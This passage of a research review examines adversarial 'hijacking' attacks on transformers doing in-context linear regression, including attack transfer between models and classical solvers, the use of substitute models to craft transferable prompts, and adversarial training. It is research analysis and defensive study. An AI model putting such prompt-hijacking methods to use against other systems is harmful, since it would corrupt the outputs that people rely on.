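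The 16-layer model also complicates the trend. In their comparison with OLS, Anwar and colleagues say that this model always behaved anomalously and that the 12-layer and 2-layer models sometimes did. They saw similar anomalies in transfer between transformers. All the models were trained with the same learning rate and number of steps, which may not have suited the deepest one. The larger models were about equally accurate on ordinary prompts, so an outright training failure is unlikely, but a few unusual models could still account for part of the apparent effect of size.

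Poor transfer offers limited security, because the false examples were chosen to hijack one model, not several. An attacker who doesn't know the target's weights could train a few substitute models and search for a prompt that hijacks all of them. Such a prompt would be a harder test of whether large models are safe from attacks developed on other models.

### Attacks between transformers and classical methods

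In the third test, Anwar and colleagues used the formulas from Theorem 4.1 to replace the features or the label of the first example in each prompt. These prompts hijacked linear transformers but not GPT-2-style models. The result was the same at every depth tested, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that GPT-2-style models do not carry out one step of gradient descent.

That conclusion is sound, but it was already clear from accuracy on clean prompts, where a single gradient step does far worse than these models. The test also doesn't show whether GPT-2-style models take many gradient steps, one or more per layer, because the formulas apply only to a single step.

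The comparison with OLS is more informative because OLS and the transformers are both accurate on clean prompts. Anwar and colleagues used gradient search to alter prompts to attack OLS, then gave those prompts to transformers. They also tested OLS on prompts altered to attack the transformers. They measured the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions, rather than the distance to the target. This difference tended to grow as α increased and the target moved further from the right answer.

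With feature attacks, the predictions of transformers and OLS stayed much closer when the attack was built on OLS than when it was built on a transformer. Even on the OLS-based attacks, only some transformers gave answers similar to those of OLS. Anwar and colleagues suggest that transformers share some of the weaknesses of OLS and have others of their own. With label attacks, this asymmetry appeared only in the 12-layer and 16-layer models.

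The asymmetry may partly reflect differences between the two searches. For features, the search on OLS took ten times as many steps, but each step was a hundredth the size. The OLS attacks may therefore have left the false examples closer to ordinary data, where the methods agree. Comparing attacks that change the examples by equal amounts would settle this.

### Different algorithms or different parameters

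Anwar and colleagues conclude that large transformers with the same architecture and training recipe may learn different algorithms from different random seeds, and they describe this as the first evidence of its kind. They also conclude that GPT-2-style transformers implement neither a single step of gradient descent nor ordinary least squares.

The second conclusion challenges an established line of work. Anwar and colleagues list the 2022 papers by Garg and colleagues and by Akyürek and colleagues among those arguing that GPT-2-style models learn OLS. Also in 2022, von Oswald (an author of the new paper too) and colleagues constructed weights that let linear attention perform gradient descent, and found that trained weights closely matched them. The new results are evidence against GPT-2-style models also using a single step of gradient descent, but they do not contradict the 2022 finding,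 which concerned linear attention.

The evidence that models trained from different seeds learn different algorithms is weaker. It comes from few seeds, with three models of each type in the main experiments, and Anwar and colleagues did not examine the models' internal computations. They acknowledge that the models could be running one algorithm with different parameters.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose two models both run gradient descent on the examples, one step per layer, but the second uses a 5% smaller step size. On ordinary prompts each step reduces the error, so both models end up near the right answer. But a false example with a very long feature vector can make every step overshoot. If the first model's error reverses sign and doubles at each step, the second model's error also reverses sign but grows by a factor of only 1.85. The table shows the resulting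 gap between their fitted weights in the overshooting direction.

| Number of steps | Second model's weight as a share of the first's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 8 | 53% |
| 16 | 29% |

Models that run the same algorithm with slightly different parameters can therefore produce the pattern in the first test, where attacks transfer well between shallow models and poorly between deep ones. GPT-2-style models would not follow these numbers because they rescale their internal vectors between layers, but worsening transfer with depth does not by itself imply different algorithms.

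There is also evidence that models trained from different seeds can learn the same algorithm. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained multi-layer linear-attention models to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. They simplified the trained weights to a short update rule in which only three numbers varied from layer to layer. Averaged over ten seeds, the rule reproduced the models' activations at every layer with a squared difference of less than 0.0006 per entry. The same rule emerged when they restricted the size of the attention layers or split the data between simulated machines.

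These models had no softmax, so they may have had fewer ways to solve the problem than GPT-2-style models. Still, by extracting the algorithm from the weights, Lutz and colleagues could show that it was the same. The claim that large GPT-2-style models learn different algorithms needs evidence of this kind.

### Later evidence on what transformers compute

Two other studies from 2025 support the view that softmax transformers do not run standard least-squares methods exactly. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues gave transformers noise-free problems with 20 examples and five features. If each layer performed a step of gradient descent, the error should have kept falling with depth until it reached the limit of computer arithmetic, around 10⁻¹⁴. Instead, it stalled near 10⁻⁸ and differed very little between 32 and 64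 layers.

When a 12-layer model was tested on problems with hidden weights, and therefore labels, ten times as large as usual, its squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸. OLS and gradient descent from zero with a fixed step size are both linear in the labels, so multiplying every label by ten multiplies their predictions by ten and their squared error by only 100. This is strong evidence, obtained without an optimized attack, that the model was not running either method in a general form.

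Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to multiplication, which gradient descent needs at every step. An 8-layer transformer trained only to multiply pairs of numbers reached an error of about 10⁻⁶, and they proved that one layer of softmax attention with a single head cannot square its inputs exactly. A transformer could still run an approximation of gradient descent that works well only for numbers of the usual size. Hijacking attacks can move examples far outside that range, where the differences between two such approximations would show.

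Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, used GPT-2-style models with the same 20 dimensions and 40 examples as Anwar and colleagues. They trained the models on features from a 10-dimensional subspace and tested them on features from the perpendicular directions. The models' error rose sharply, while OLS worked equally well on both sets of features. Even on the kind of data they were trained on, the models' error was orders of magnitude above that of OLS once there were enough examples to determine the weights.

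The first of these results is not conclusive, because a model that has never seen features in ten of the directions could not have learned to read them. It could fail there even if it ran OLS on the directions it knew. Hill and colleagues tested a simple version of this explanation by running OLS on only the familiar part of each input, and the errors did not match the transformer's. But this test does not rule out that the unfamiliar part may have disturbed the transformer's computation. The objection does not apply to the transformers that Anwar and colleagues attacked, which had trained on all 20 directions.

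The most direct evidence of different solvers comes from much smaller models. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (July 2026), Hagiwara studied regression with one feature and a constant. The OLS slope is C/V, where C is the covariance of the feature and the label and V is the variance of the feature. Linear attention can multiply and add but cannot divide. Hagiwara showed by construction that a two-layer model can do the division with layer normalization, which divides a vector by its standard deviation.

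If a trained model uses this method, one divided by that standard deviation should rise and fall with 1/V from prompt to prompt. Hagiwara trained ten models with different data and starting weights, and the correlation ranged from about zero to 0.93. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), Hagiwara repeated the experiment in November with a mask that kept the query out of the averages. This lowered the errors, and the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.99. The table gives the four most accurate models from each experiment.

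| Experiment | Average squared error | Correlation with 1/V |
|---|---|---|
| July | 0.00063 | 0.51 |
| July | 0.00072 | 0.91 |
| July | 0.00074 | 0.10 |
| July | 0.00088 | 0.60 |
| November | 0.000058 | 0.97 |
| November | 0.000090 | 0.46 |
| November | 0.000095 | 0.35 |
| November | 0.000096 | 0.82 |

Models with almost equal errors differed widely in how closely they matched the proposed method. In the July paper, Hagiwara concludes that "there may be different types of solver". This fits the suggestion of Anwar and colleagues, but a low correlation shows only that one particular normalization step is not doing the division as expected. The model might divide somewhere else, and nobody has identified the alternative solvers. The models differed in their training data as well as their seeds.

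In the November paper, the most accurate model's output matched the OLS formula, with coefficients within 0.003 of the correct values, but its weights did not match the hand-built version. Different parts of the network produced unneeded terms of opposite sign, which canceled in the final answer. An attack would transfer perfectly between two models that compute exactly the same function, even if their weights differ, so different weights are not enough to explain failed transfer. The models' outputs on altered prompts must also differ.

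Hagiwara also found that four steps of ordinary gradient descent, with a well-chosen step size, had an error of 0.000061, almost the same as the best model's 0.000058. Accuracy alone would not distinguish the two methods, but Hagiwara argues that a two-layer model is probably too shallow to perform four steps.

Researchers still disagree about which algorithm transformers learn. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) lists accounts based on preconditioned gradient descent, Newton-type methods (which also use curvature), a corrected form of gradient descent, and ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). These accounts concern different architectures and training conditions, so several could be right.

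### Replication and the transfer of defenses

No one appears to have published a repeat of the transfer experiments as of December 2026, though later papers cite them. For example, *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) mentions the poor transfer in one sentence of its literature review. That paper is about classification, and it proves that a softmax attention layer trained to imitate one step of gradient descent instead learns normalized gradient descent, a variant that fixes the length of each step. A model can therefore learn a different algorithm from the one that produced its training answers.

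Repeating the experiments with more seeds would take fairly little compute, since the largest model in the original experiments has fewer than 13 million parameters. The repeat could also compare the models' outputs as an altered example moves gradually away from normal data, which would show whether the outputs diverge slowly or abruptly.

Anwar and colleagues attacked each adversarially trained model with false examples optimized against that same model. They did not test whether defenses transfer between models, so it is unknown whether attacked prompts made for one transformer could train another to resist hijacking. Attacks transfer poorly between large models, and prompts that fail to hijack the second model may do little to train it. But adversarial training worked with only five search steps per prompt, so the training attacks may not need to be very strong.
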